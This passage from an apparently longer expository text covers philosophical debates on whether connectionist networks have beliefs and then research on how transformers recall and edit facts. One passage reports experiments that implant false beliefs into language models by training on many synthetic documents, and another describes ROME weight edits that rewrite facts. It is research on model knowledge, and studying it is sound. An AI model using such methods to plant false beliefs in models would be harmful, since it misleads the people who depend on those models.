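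| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats have | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish have | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

The network has 64 weights from the input units to the hidden units and four from the hidden units to the output unit. Each hidden unit and the output unit also has a bias, a constant that it adds to the sum of its weighted inputs. These 73 numbers persist between uses. For "Dogs have fur", the hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently percentages), which last only until the next input.

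Sixteen true-or-false answers take at most 16 bits, so a plain list would have needed far less storage than the network's weights. But a list would have no entry for "Cats have legs", which the network correctly classified as true, or for "Cats have scales", which it correctly classified as false. Where the training set includes the same property for both cats and dogs, the two answers agree, so treating cats like dogs was a good way to answer propositions missing from the set.

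Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from Network A's.

### Why there might be no beliefs

People ordinarily explain what others do by what they believe and want, a practice that philosophers call folk psychology. Ramsey and colleagues say that it treats each belief as a separate state that has its own meaning and can have its own effects. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used either belief or both to reach that conclusion, and people assume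 that there is a fact about which he used.

Older computer models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, for example, every proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves, and a programmer can delete one node and leave the rest alone. Network A has no such nodes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In ordinary belief talk, beliefs are separate states that can act one at a time.
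2. In Network A, many weights contribute to every answer, and any one weight helps to encode many propositions. No part of the network represents just one of them.
3. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Cats have fur" played a part in its answer to some other question.
4. If human memory works this way, nothing in people matches the ordinary conception of a belief. Beliefs would go the way of caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought heat consisted of.

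The conclusion is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues take no position on whether human memory works this way. They also restrict it to networks proposed as theories of the mind itself. A network that merely described how brain tissue carries out a more traditional mental program would give no reason to doubt that beliefs exist.

Their second argument is about generalisation. Psychologists expect people who believe that dogs have fur to have something in common. Networks A and B both hold this information, as would any number of others trained on slightly different lists, but Ramsey and colleagues see nothing that these networks share at the level of units and weights.

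### Taking one proposition out

Their table of codes makes Network B a less convincing example than they thought. The codes for the seven original properties all begin with 00, whereas the code for eggs is 11001000. The ninth and tenth input units are therefore off for all the original propositions. An input unit that is off adds nothing to any sum, so the eight weights leading from these two units make a difference only when the sentence is about eggs.

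Someone could change the four weights from the ninth unit so that "Fish have eggs" gives the hidden units exactly the sums they get from "Fish have legs". Network B would then classify "Fish have eggs" as false, and its other sixteen answers wouldn't change. Someone could also add the proposition to Network A by changing the same four weights by hand. That is much like what happened to Henry and his car keys.

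This works partly by luck. The four weights belong to the word "eggs" rather than to the proposition, so changing them would also affect "Dogs have eggs". There are no such weights for "Dogs have fur", because every input unit that is on for it is also on for other propositions. The claim that everything is mixed together may hold for a network with a different code, but showing that requires removing weights and seeing which answers change.

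*Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, 1994) replied with what they considered a clear counterexample. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (Egan, 1995) describes it as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over the network. A defender of the original argument can ask whether the parts that work separately are the same parts that are spread out, because the example shows less than it seems to if they aren't.

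Ramsey and colleagues admit that a network like theirs might contain a hidden system of separate items, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. In 1990 they could fairly say it was up to their critics to find it. Researchers now have methods for splitting a network's weights into parts, so they can investigate the question experimentally.

### Items in the activations

Some critics suggested that the belief could instead be the pattern of four values that each sentence produces in the hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last for years and people have a great many at once, while a network has one pattern at a time and loses it when the input changes. This seems right. Anna's picture of her breakfast table is also temporary, so it isn't what she kept from breakfast.

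Activations may still help with the second argument. The philosopher Andy Clark pointed to NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English text. When researchers sorted its hidden activation patterns by similarity, the patterns fell into groups such as vowels and consonants. Networks that started from different random weights ended up with different weights but much the same groups, so they did have something in common, which was visible in their activations.

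The physicist and cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky thought that traditional descriptions of the mind could be useful approximations. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), the numbers in a network stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. He compares his networks to quantum mechanics and the older models to classical mechanics. Ramsey and colleagues notice that the comparison is awkward for them, because physicists who accepted quantum mechanics still believed that planets exist.

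Egan objects to the move from the second step to the third because Ramsey and colleagues assume, without argument, that a representation must be a separate part of the network to have effects. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as a distinct item that causes the disease, even if its chemical components form no natural unit in biochemistry. Beliefs could likewise be separate items in folk psychology without being separate items in a theory of networks.

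### Which belief did it?

We still need a way to tell which of Clouseau's beliefs led him to his conclusion. Clark proposed a test, which Stich discusses in *Do True Believers Exist?*. A belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. If someone sees a car crash and dials 999, she wouldn't have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but she would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. The test doesn't require beliefs to be stored separately. Networks A and B provide a rough example. Both classify "Dogs have fur" as true, but only B learned about eggs, so what B learned about eggs isn't the reason for its answer.

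Stich replies that the test fails when a person has two sufficient reasons. Suppose Clouseau in fact relied on his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so by Clark's test the belief about the train didn't cause it. This is a weakness in the test, but it has nothing to do with networks, because the test would give the same wrong result for a mind that stored each belief separately.

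Egan suggests what may be a better account, in which the connections explain the beliefs a person has all the time and the current pattern of activation explains which of them the person is using now. If Clouseau's brain represented the train but not the hotel while he was reasoning, then his belief about the train led to his conclusion. Network A can't model this, because it goes from a sentence to an answer in a single pass and doesn't reason from anything.

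Stich later came to doubt the last step of the argument as well. Even if many of folk psychology's claims about beliefs are false, it doesn't follow that beliefs don't exist. That depends on how much of a theory can be wrong before its words stop referring to anything, and he now thinks that question generally has no right answer in cases like this one.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

"The network represents that dogs have fur" can mean several things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three in his 1983 essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. A system represents a proposition explicitly if it contains a physical structure with that meaning, such as a string of symbols, and a mechanism for reading such structures. It represents a proposition implicitly if the proposition follows logically from what it represents explicitly. It represents a proposition tacitly if its makeup enables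 it to act accordingly, without any structure that states the proposition. For example, a pocket calculator contains no sentence stating that 2 + 3 = 5, but its circuits produce the right answer.

By these definitions, Network A represents "Dogs have fur" tacitly. "Cats have legs" is not implicit, because it doesn't follow logically from the propositions in the training set, and the network doesn't hold those propositions as sentences anyway.

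David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that whether information is explicit depends on how readily a system can use it, not on whether it looks like a sentence. Information is explicit if the system can get at it without further computation, or at least in a short and fixed time. A telephone directory ordered by name contains the name of whoever has a particular number, but that name isn't explicit in Kirsh's sense to someone who knows only the number, because finding it could mean reading the whole book. By speed alone, Network A does rather well, because it answers every question in the same two steps. Information in the same weights can therefore be explicit under one definition and not the other.

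Nobody can hold all their beliefs explicitly in Dennett's sense, because people have endlessly many, such as the belief that kangaroos don't wear ties. Egan notes that theories on which thinking consists of handling inner sentences have the same problem, and that their defenders treat most standing beliefs as dispositions.

Some philosophers think that believing something consists entirely in having certain dispositions. Dennett gives the example of a chess program that someone described as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description fit the program's play and helped people beat it, although nothing like it was written in the code. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to match, closely enough, the pattern of dispositions that people associate with that belief. Someone who believes that dogs have fur will say so when asked, expect fur when she strokes a dog,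 be surprised by a bald one, and infer that dogs leave hairs on the sofa. Network A hardly counts as a believer because it has only one of these dispositions, a counterpart of saying "true", and not because it stores all its propositions in the same weights.

Ramsey and colleagues reply that dispositions last long enough to be beliefs but aren't separate enough. The weights that dispose Network A to give one answer also dispose it to give the others, so one disposition can't be active while another is inactive. This objection would be decisive if the disposition alone had to explain which belief was at work, but the temporary activations may be able to explain that.

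### What the connections hold and what people experience

The difference between weights and activations may also matter for consciousness. O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, propose that a person experiences at any moment whatever the brain's networks are representing explicitly, by which they mean in stable patterns of activation. In their view, information stored in the connections is unconscious until it helps produce such a pattern.

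O'Brien and Opie distinguish two kinds of theory of consciousness. On a process theory, a representation becomes conscious because of what the brain does with it, such as making it available for speech and planning. On a vehicle theory, it is conscious because of the form it takes. They think most theorists chose the first kind because they pictured the mind as a conventional computer. A computer stores explicit symbols and uses them in its calculations, and people are plainly not aware of everything they have stored. If the mind were like that, explicit representation couldn't be enough for consciousness.

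In a network, by contrast, knowledge is stored in the connections, where it isn't explicit. The connections also turn one pattern into the next. A network can therefore store and process information unconsciously without containing any unconscious explicit representation, so O'Brien and Opie can say that all explicit representations are conscious. Their argument removes an obstacle to the theory but isn't direct evidence for it.

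Experiments in which people respond to words or pictures that they say they didn't notice seem to be evidence against this view. O'Brien and Opie question whether these experiments rule out a brief or faint experience that people failed to report.

*Quantities of qualia* (1999), one of the commentaries published alongside the article, doubts that O'Brien and Opie have ruled out a vehicle theory for conventional computers. For instance, one could propose that only the symbols a computer is currently working on are conscious. O'Brien and Opie could answer that a symbol has the same form on a disk as it does in use, so this would still be a theory about what the machine does with the symbol. The commentary also asks how the activity of many units adds up to one experience. O'Brien and Opie hold that an experience has many parts, each produced at a different place in the brain. This answers the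 question for sights and sounds that occur together, but it makes it harder to see why they seem to belong to one person.

In his commentary *What's new here?*, whose abstract is on PhilArchive, Bruce Mangan says that nearly all current network models conflict with the theory's view of unconscious processing. In Network A, for example, the hidden units settle on four values on the way to an answer, and modellers usually think of such intermediate results as unconscious. If a network in the brain did the same, the theory would count those values as part of someone's experience. O'Brien and Opie can reply that activity is unconscious until it settles, and that people experience more than they can report. The second claim protects the theory but also makes it difficult to test. Mangan thought settling might be worth investigating as the switch that makes a network conscious.

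The research on working memory suggests a possible test of the theory. If people hold an unattended item only in the connections between their nerve cells, the theory predicts that they don't experience it until a later signal revives it. If faint but steady activity carries the item, as the reanalysis of the brain's alpha rhythm suggests, the theory seems to imply that they experience it the whole time. The theory concerns physical networks of nerve cells, so it doesn't settle which part of a running language model, if any, could have experiences.

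### Do language models have beliefs?

A large language model can do far more of what we expect from a believer than Network A can. It can say that dogs have fur, explain why, and advise someone with an allergy. It can also write the opposite if the prompt asks for a story about hairless dogs, so its output alone doesn't show what, if anything, it believes.

Many researchers therefore train a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested some early probes and found that they did badly when the statements contained the word "not". A probe that labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true is probably detecting something other than truth.

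In a paper that first appeared in 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions that an internal state should meet, each to a reasonable degree, before anyone calls it a belief:

- It is accurate, at least on subjects that the model had a chance to learn about.
- It is coherent, so that a model that gives a statement a probability of 0.9 gives its negation about 0.1.
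- It is uniform, which means that the model represents truth in the same way for geography as for biology.
- The model uses it, so that changing the state changes what the model goes on to do.

The last condition deals with the worry of Ramsey and colleagues about beliefs that have no effects of their own, and we can test it without finding a separate part for each belief. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out a theory of what such tests establish. Suppose someone thinks that a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them. She runs it on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activations she takes to represent the first sum with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If she is right, the network should answer 12, because 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The state she replaces can be spread over hundreds of units. If such replacements keep producing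 the predicted answers, the state plays the role her explanation gives it, whether or not it looks like a separate item.

A test of this kind examines activations, which show what a model is using at the moment. Testing for standing beliefs requires looking at what the weights dispose the model to do across many situations. Stewart Slocum and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) by trying to give models new beliefs, many of them false. They checked whether a model applied the new claim to questions several steps removed from it, whether it stuck to the claim when challenged, and whether the claim looked like the model's other knowledge when probed. Stating the claim in the prompt and editing a few weights directly both gave shallow results. Further training on many artificial documents that took the claim for granted often produced something that behaved much like ordinary knowledge,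 but it often failed for claims that contradicted basic facts about the world. Those new beliefs were easy to overturn, and probes could tell them apart from what the model already knew.

Henry needs to hear only once that the keys are in the refrigerator, and critics had already objected that Ramsey and colleagues' networks couldn't learn a single fact so easily. A language model can use a fact it has read once for as long as the fact remains in its prompt, but according to these results, it needs a great many documents to form a lasting and well-connected belief. On Schwitzgebel's account, there needn't be a sharp line between having such a belief and not having it. A model that repeats a claim, draws some of the right conclusions from it and drops it under pressure believes it in some respects and not in others, as people sometimes do.

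## How a language model produces a fact it has learned

A language model will usually continue the words "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't mention Seattle, and general knowledge of towers and cities wouldn't single it out, so by the accounting test the information must be in the weights, though not necessarily as a sentence about the Space Needle. Since 2020, researchers have traced how transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, produce such answers. They now understand the process fairly well, but it has become less clear that a fact has a particular place in the weights.

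### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Needle", for example, may become "Need" and "le". Training has given the model a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, called an embedding, and the model starts with a copy of the right embedding at each position in the prompt. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them:

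h(new) = h(old) + a + m.

Here h is the list at one position, a is what the layer's attention part adds and m is what its feed-forward part adds. Layers only add to h, so h is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the model multiplies the list by three tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value, which are themselves lists of numbers. To update a position with query q, it compares q with the key of that position and of every earlier one, and gives position j the share

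pⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d),

where d is the length of the query. It then adds up the values in these proportions and, after one more multiplication by a table of weights, adds the result to the running sum. If the scores q·k/√d for three positions are 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% and the others about 11% each. Spens and Burgess's model of the hippocampus retrieves memories with a formula of the same form, but there the items are lasting memories, while here they come from the prompt. Each layer has several sets of these tables, called attention heads, which work in parallel.

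The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's list of numbers by one table of weights, applies a simple function f, and multiplies the result by a second table. These two tables contain about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer layer.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that this calculation resembles looking something up. Leaving out some constants, they wrote it as

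FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ,

where x is the list that comes in, kᵢ is a list of weights from the first table and vᵢ is a list from the second. The more x resembles the key kᵢ, the more of the value vᵢ the layer adds. Confusingly, attention has keys and values too. Attention computes its keys and values from the prompt, whereas those of a feed-forward layer are weights and stay the same for every prompt. Only the coefficients f(x·kᵢ) are new.

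"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examines a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 pairs of keys and values in each layer. For each of ten random keys per layer, the researchers found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that produced the largest coefficients, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the sentence beginnings often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often about the same topic, such as television series.

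Some values in the upper layers also predicted the next word. The researchers translated each value into a ranking of words and checked whether the top word matched the one that followed the key's best example. It did for up to 3.5% of the pairs in a layer, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. So a few pairs work like a rule linking a pattern to the word that follows it, but most don't.

The model combines many key-value pairs at once. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value. The echo in Hintzman's memory model was a similar blend, but each of his traces came from one episode, whereas training adjusts a feed-forward value slightly with each of a vast number of texts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that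 people can interpret these pairs almost as well as features found by training a separate network on the activations.

### Three steps to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the recall of facts through two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly. Applied to the Space Needle, their account goes as follows:

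1. Early attention layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token, "le", and feed-forward layers add attributes of the Space Needle there.
2. Attention carries information about what the sentence asks for, from words such as "city", to the last position in the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last position draws on the list at "le" and extracts the city.

The model adds many attributes in the first step because the words that determine which one is needed may come later. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so nothing at "le" can depend on the later word "city". To identify these attributes, the researchers translated the list of numbers at the end of a name into words. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject, not counting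 common words, also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. This proportion fell by about 88% when the researchers set the output of ten successive early feed-forward layers to zero, but by less than 30% when they did the same with attention.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised version of this step. The tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" together activate a feature for Michael Jordan, and whenever that feature is active, the weights leading from it add facts about him. In a real network the features overlap, so the weights for one fact are harder to separate from the weights for another.

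To study the later steps, the researchers prevented the last position from attending to certain words. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in somewhat earlier layers. In 68% of the prompts for GPT-2, at least one attention layer added a list with the answer at the top to the last position. In the subject's list, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 words. Attention therefore selected the answer rather than copying whatever was most prominent. In 30% of these cases, the weights of an attention head themselves linked the subject to the answer, so feed-forward layers aren't the only place where a model keeps facts. The translation into words is approximate, particularly in early layers.

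| Stage | What training has fixed | What the model computes for this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the tokens | An embedding for every token | The sequence of embeddings for these tokens |
| Assembling the name | The tables for queries, keys and values | How much "le" draws on "Space" and "Need" |
| Adding attributes | The keys and values of the feed-forward layers | The coefficients and the resulting blend of values |
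| Extracting the city | The tables of the upper attention heads | How much the last position draws on "le", and what it gets from there |
| Answering | The table that turns a list into scores for tokens | The probability of "Seattle" |

The model rebuilds its representation of the Space Needle for each prompt, including attributes it doesn't need to answer the question. The representation is therefore a reconstruction, but its details come from the weights. Anna's image of the blue mug is similar in this respect.

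### Causal tracing

The year before, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had introduced a way of finding out which activations matter for a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record all its activations.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
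3. They add the noise again, but put back the original activations at one position in one layer.

If the probability of the right answer recovers in the third run, the restored activations carried information about the subject that the answer depends on. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the list of activations at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applied the method to spoken questions and found weaker but detectable signs that recall is localised.

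Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve the fact when the model reaches the end of the name, and conjectured that any one of these layers could hold a given fact. Causal tracing alone can't establish this, because it tests activations rather than weights. If restoring the list in layer 15 brings back "Seattle", the relevant information had reached that point, but the weights that supplied it could be in any earlier layer, and weights in later layers may still need to add to it. The researchers therefore changed the weights next.

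### Writing one association into a table of weights

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second table of a feed-forward layer as a memory W that turns a key k into a value Wk. The key is the list of coefficients that the layer computes at the end of the subject's name. To make a particular key k* produce a new value v*, the method replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

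v* − Wk* is the new value minus the present one. C describes the keys that the layer usually receives, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Including C makes the change depend less on what k* has in common with other keys. The added table has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single list of numbers.

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), and the key for Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, is (0.6, 0.8). The value (1, 0) stands for Seattle and (0, 1) for Paris. A table W with the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0) gives Seattle for both keys. Moving the Space Needle to Paris in the table requires changing its output by (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).

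The simplest edit leaves out C and adds (−1, 0) to the table's first row and (1, 0) to its second. If C comes from the two keys in the example, then C⁻¹k* = (1, −0.75), and ROME adds (−1, 0.75) to the first row and (1, −0.75) to the second. The new table Ŵ then has the rows (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75).

| Table | Output for the Space Needle | Output for Pike Place Market |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0), Seattle | (1, 0), Seattle |
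| After the simple edit | (0, 1), Paris | (0.4, 0.6), closer to Paris |
| After the ROME edit | (0, 1), Paris | (1, 0), Seattle |

The simple edit also changes the output for the market because the two keys overlap. ROME avoids this because multiplying (1, −0.75) by the market's key, (0.6, 0.8), gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. In a real layer, there are far more possible keys than numbers in a key, so no edit can leave the outputs for all other keys unchanged.

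ROME finds the new value by searching for a list of numbers that makes the model give the new answer, while changing as little as possible how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in practically every case, and in 96% of cases when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the old answer was more probable than the new one 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit and 40% after ordinary further training on the new fact.

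The edit also affected sentences that didn't mention the new fact. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine. The edit hadn't specified any medical achievements, so the model filled in one typical of his new profession. The edit left the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, unchanged.

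### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing works best in the layers with the largest causal tracing effects, as it should if tracing shows where a fact is stored. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, they found practically no relation. The layers with the largest effects differed from fact to fact, and many lay outside the range that researchers normally edit. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this to only 94.8%.

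The result was much the same for rephrased prompts, for other editing methods and for erasing a fact instead of replacing it. These checks matter because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Tracing helped most when the editing task also had noise in the subject's name, and even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

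Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the score for Seattle, and someone edits a sixth to add 10 to the score for Paris. The model will answer "Paris", although the other five layers still add 5 to the score for Seattle. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the old fact was in the edited layer, or that the model has lost it. The experiments in which light made mice freeze had a similar limitation.

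More recent work suggests that a fact may depend on several layers at once. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 2,000 facts each, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first looked for the earliest layer after which the list for "Angela Merkel" could stay fixed and the model would still answer "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

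They then looked for layers that the name could skip. In one example, they passed Merkel's embedding directly to layer 4 and the output of layer 4 directly to layer 8. The layers in between received activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, so they couldn't contribute to the answer "German". If the answer stayed the same, those layers weren't needed. The shortest routes the search found had about 6 steps in Llama and 8 in Qwen, counting the embedding. A third of the routes in Llama and more than three-quarters of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

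For about 80% of the facts in each model, another set of layers could also produce the right answer. These alternative routes were longer and ended much deeper in the network. The researchers offer this as a reason for the mismatch Hase and colleagues found. An edit may succeed because it changes a stage the computation must pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers. Their evidence better supports the claim that recall takes several layers, because a necessary layer might only put the name into a form that another layer can use. They also don't know whether a model uses the alternative routes when nobody interferes with it, or if these routes are leftovers from training.

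### Facts that work in one direction

A person who learns that the Space Needle is the landmark of Seattle can usually also say what the landmark of Seattle is. For a language model, these can be two separate facts, and Meng and colleagues note that changing both directions takes two edits. This follows from the memory they assume, in which multiplying by the table W turns the key for the Space Needle into a value for Seattle but doesn't turn the value back into the key. In a Hopfield network, by contrast, the weight between two units is the same in both directions, so any sufficiently large part of a pattern can bring back the rest.

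Ordinary training can have the same result. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements, such as that a certain person composed a certain piece. When asked who composed the piece, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. The researchers called this the reversal curse. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Models could reverse a statement if it was in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference. Training had apparently changed the weights that lead from the first item in a statement to the second without changing those that lead back.

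These figures come from models that are now several years old. A current model may answer more such pairs correctly because its training text contains them in both orders, or because it searches the web and reads the fact from its prompt, where the order matters less. Neither would show that the model can learn a fact in one order and recall it from its weights in the other.

Edits also often fail to change facts that follow from the new one. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would be in France, and visitors would pay in euros. But if feed-forward layers add "United States" directly to the Space Needle's list, instead of deriving the country from the city, an edit to the city leaves the country as it was. This may be why Slocum and colleagues had more success with training on many documents than with editing a few weights. The documents probably spell out many of the consequences, so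 training can adjust each of them. That would suggest the weights hold many overlapping associations, rather than a single entry for the Space Needle that the model uses to answer every question about it.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Language models can combine facts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas.

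To find out, they built a replacement model, which imitates the feed-forward layers using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had developed this method on a smaller, 18-layer model. For a given prompt, the method produces a graph of which features influence which others. In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

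The researchers then tested the graph by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

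The researchers supplied California and the model's weights supplied its capital, so a memorised link between the whole question and "Austin" couldn't explain this answer. The model therefore appears to compute Texas from "Dallas" as an intermediate result, then use it as a cue for the next fact. The word "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The swap shows that the model can use such a result, but not how much its ordinary answer depends on these two steps and how much on the memorised link.

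This may be another reason edits don't always carry over. Suppose someone changes the capital of Texas to Houston, using a key from prompts that contain the word "Texas". In the Dallas prompt, the model has to compute Texas first. If it does so only after the edited layer, or in a form that doesn't match the key, the edit has no effect.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they publish are successes. Even in those cases, they think they have found only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and it takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why attention moved information from one position rather than another. The swap is better evidence than the graph because the researchers made it in the original model.

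### When the model has little to go on

The same method may help explain why models sometimes invent facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it answered that it couldn't say. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when someone asks the assistant a question. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

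Something similar happened without any interference when the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous deep learning paper that he didn't write. Some of the features for familiar names were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It seems to have recognised the name without being able to recall a paper. The answer was a typical detail that filled a gap, like the books that students remembered from an office that had none.

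How often a model guesses like this depends on its size and on how often the subject appeared in its training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references. Accuracy rose along an S-shaped curve with a combined measure of the number of weights and how well the training data covered the topic. At the bottom of the curve, models made up references that followed a standard template, and at the top, extra size made little difference. The curve explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models, and the general pattern also held in a wider group of 38. Larger models improved mainly on rarely cited work. This fits the idea that a model has limited capacity, which is mostly taken up during training by information that appears often.

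Frequent facts are also harder to override from the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models with prompts that contradicted something they had learned, for example by giving London as the capital of Poland. Models tended to keep to the memorised answer more often when they were larger or the subject was more frequent, although model families differed considerably. This resistance helps when the prompt is wrong or meant to mislead, but it is a disadvantage when the learned fact is out of date, because a correction in the prompt may have the least effect on the facts the model has learned best.

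## Looking for features in activations and for mechanisms in weights

When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Texas were active for a single forward pass. The rest of the time, any information the model had about Texas was in its weights. Researchers can study either activations or weights. In an established line of research, they record a network's activations over many inputs and look for directions that are rarely active. In a newer one, they split the weights into components, of which the network needs only a few for any one input. Both methods have to deal with networks that represent more features than they have units.

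### Five features in two activations

Researchers call this superposition. The three colours that shared two activations in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' example were in superposition, and their directions overlapped because there was no room for three right angles. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues published a toy network for studying the effect, and developers of new methods still test them on it. Its input is a list x of five numbers, each the amount of one feature and most of them zero. The network has to reproduce the list after squeezing it into two activations:

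x̂ = f(WᵀWx + b).

W is a table with two rows and five columns, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a constant, and f turns negative numbers into zero. After training, the five columns often form a regular pentagon. With rounded numbers chosen for illustration, W might look like this:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First activation | 1.20 | 0.37 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0.37 |
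| Second activation | 0 | 1.14 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.14 |

If only feature 2 is present, with an amount of 1, the activations are (0.37, 1.14). Multiplying by Wᵀ gives 1.44 for feature 2, 0.44 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1.16 for the other two. Adding b = −0.45 leaves only feature 2 above zero, and the output is (0, 0.99, 0, 0, 0). The unwanted 0.44 is called interference, and here b and f remove it. But if features 1 and 3 occur together without feature 2, the sum of their arrows points in the direction of feature 2. The output is then positive for feature 2 and zero for the two features that were present. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at once.

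### Directions in the activations

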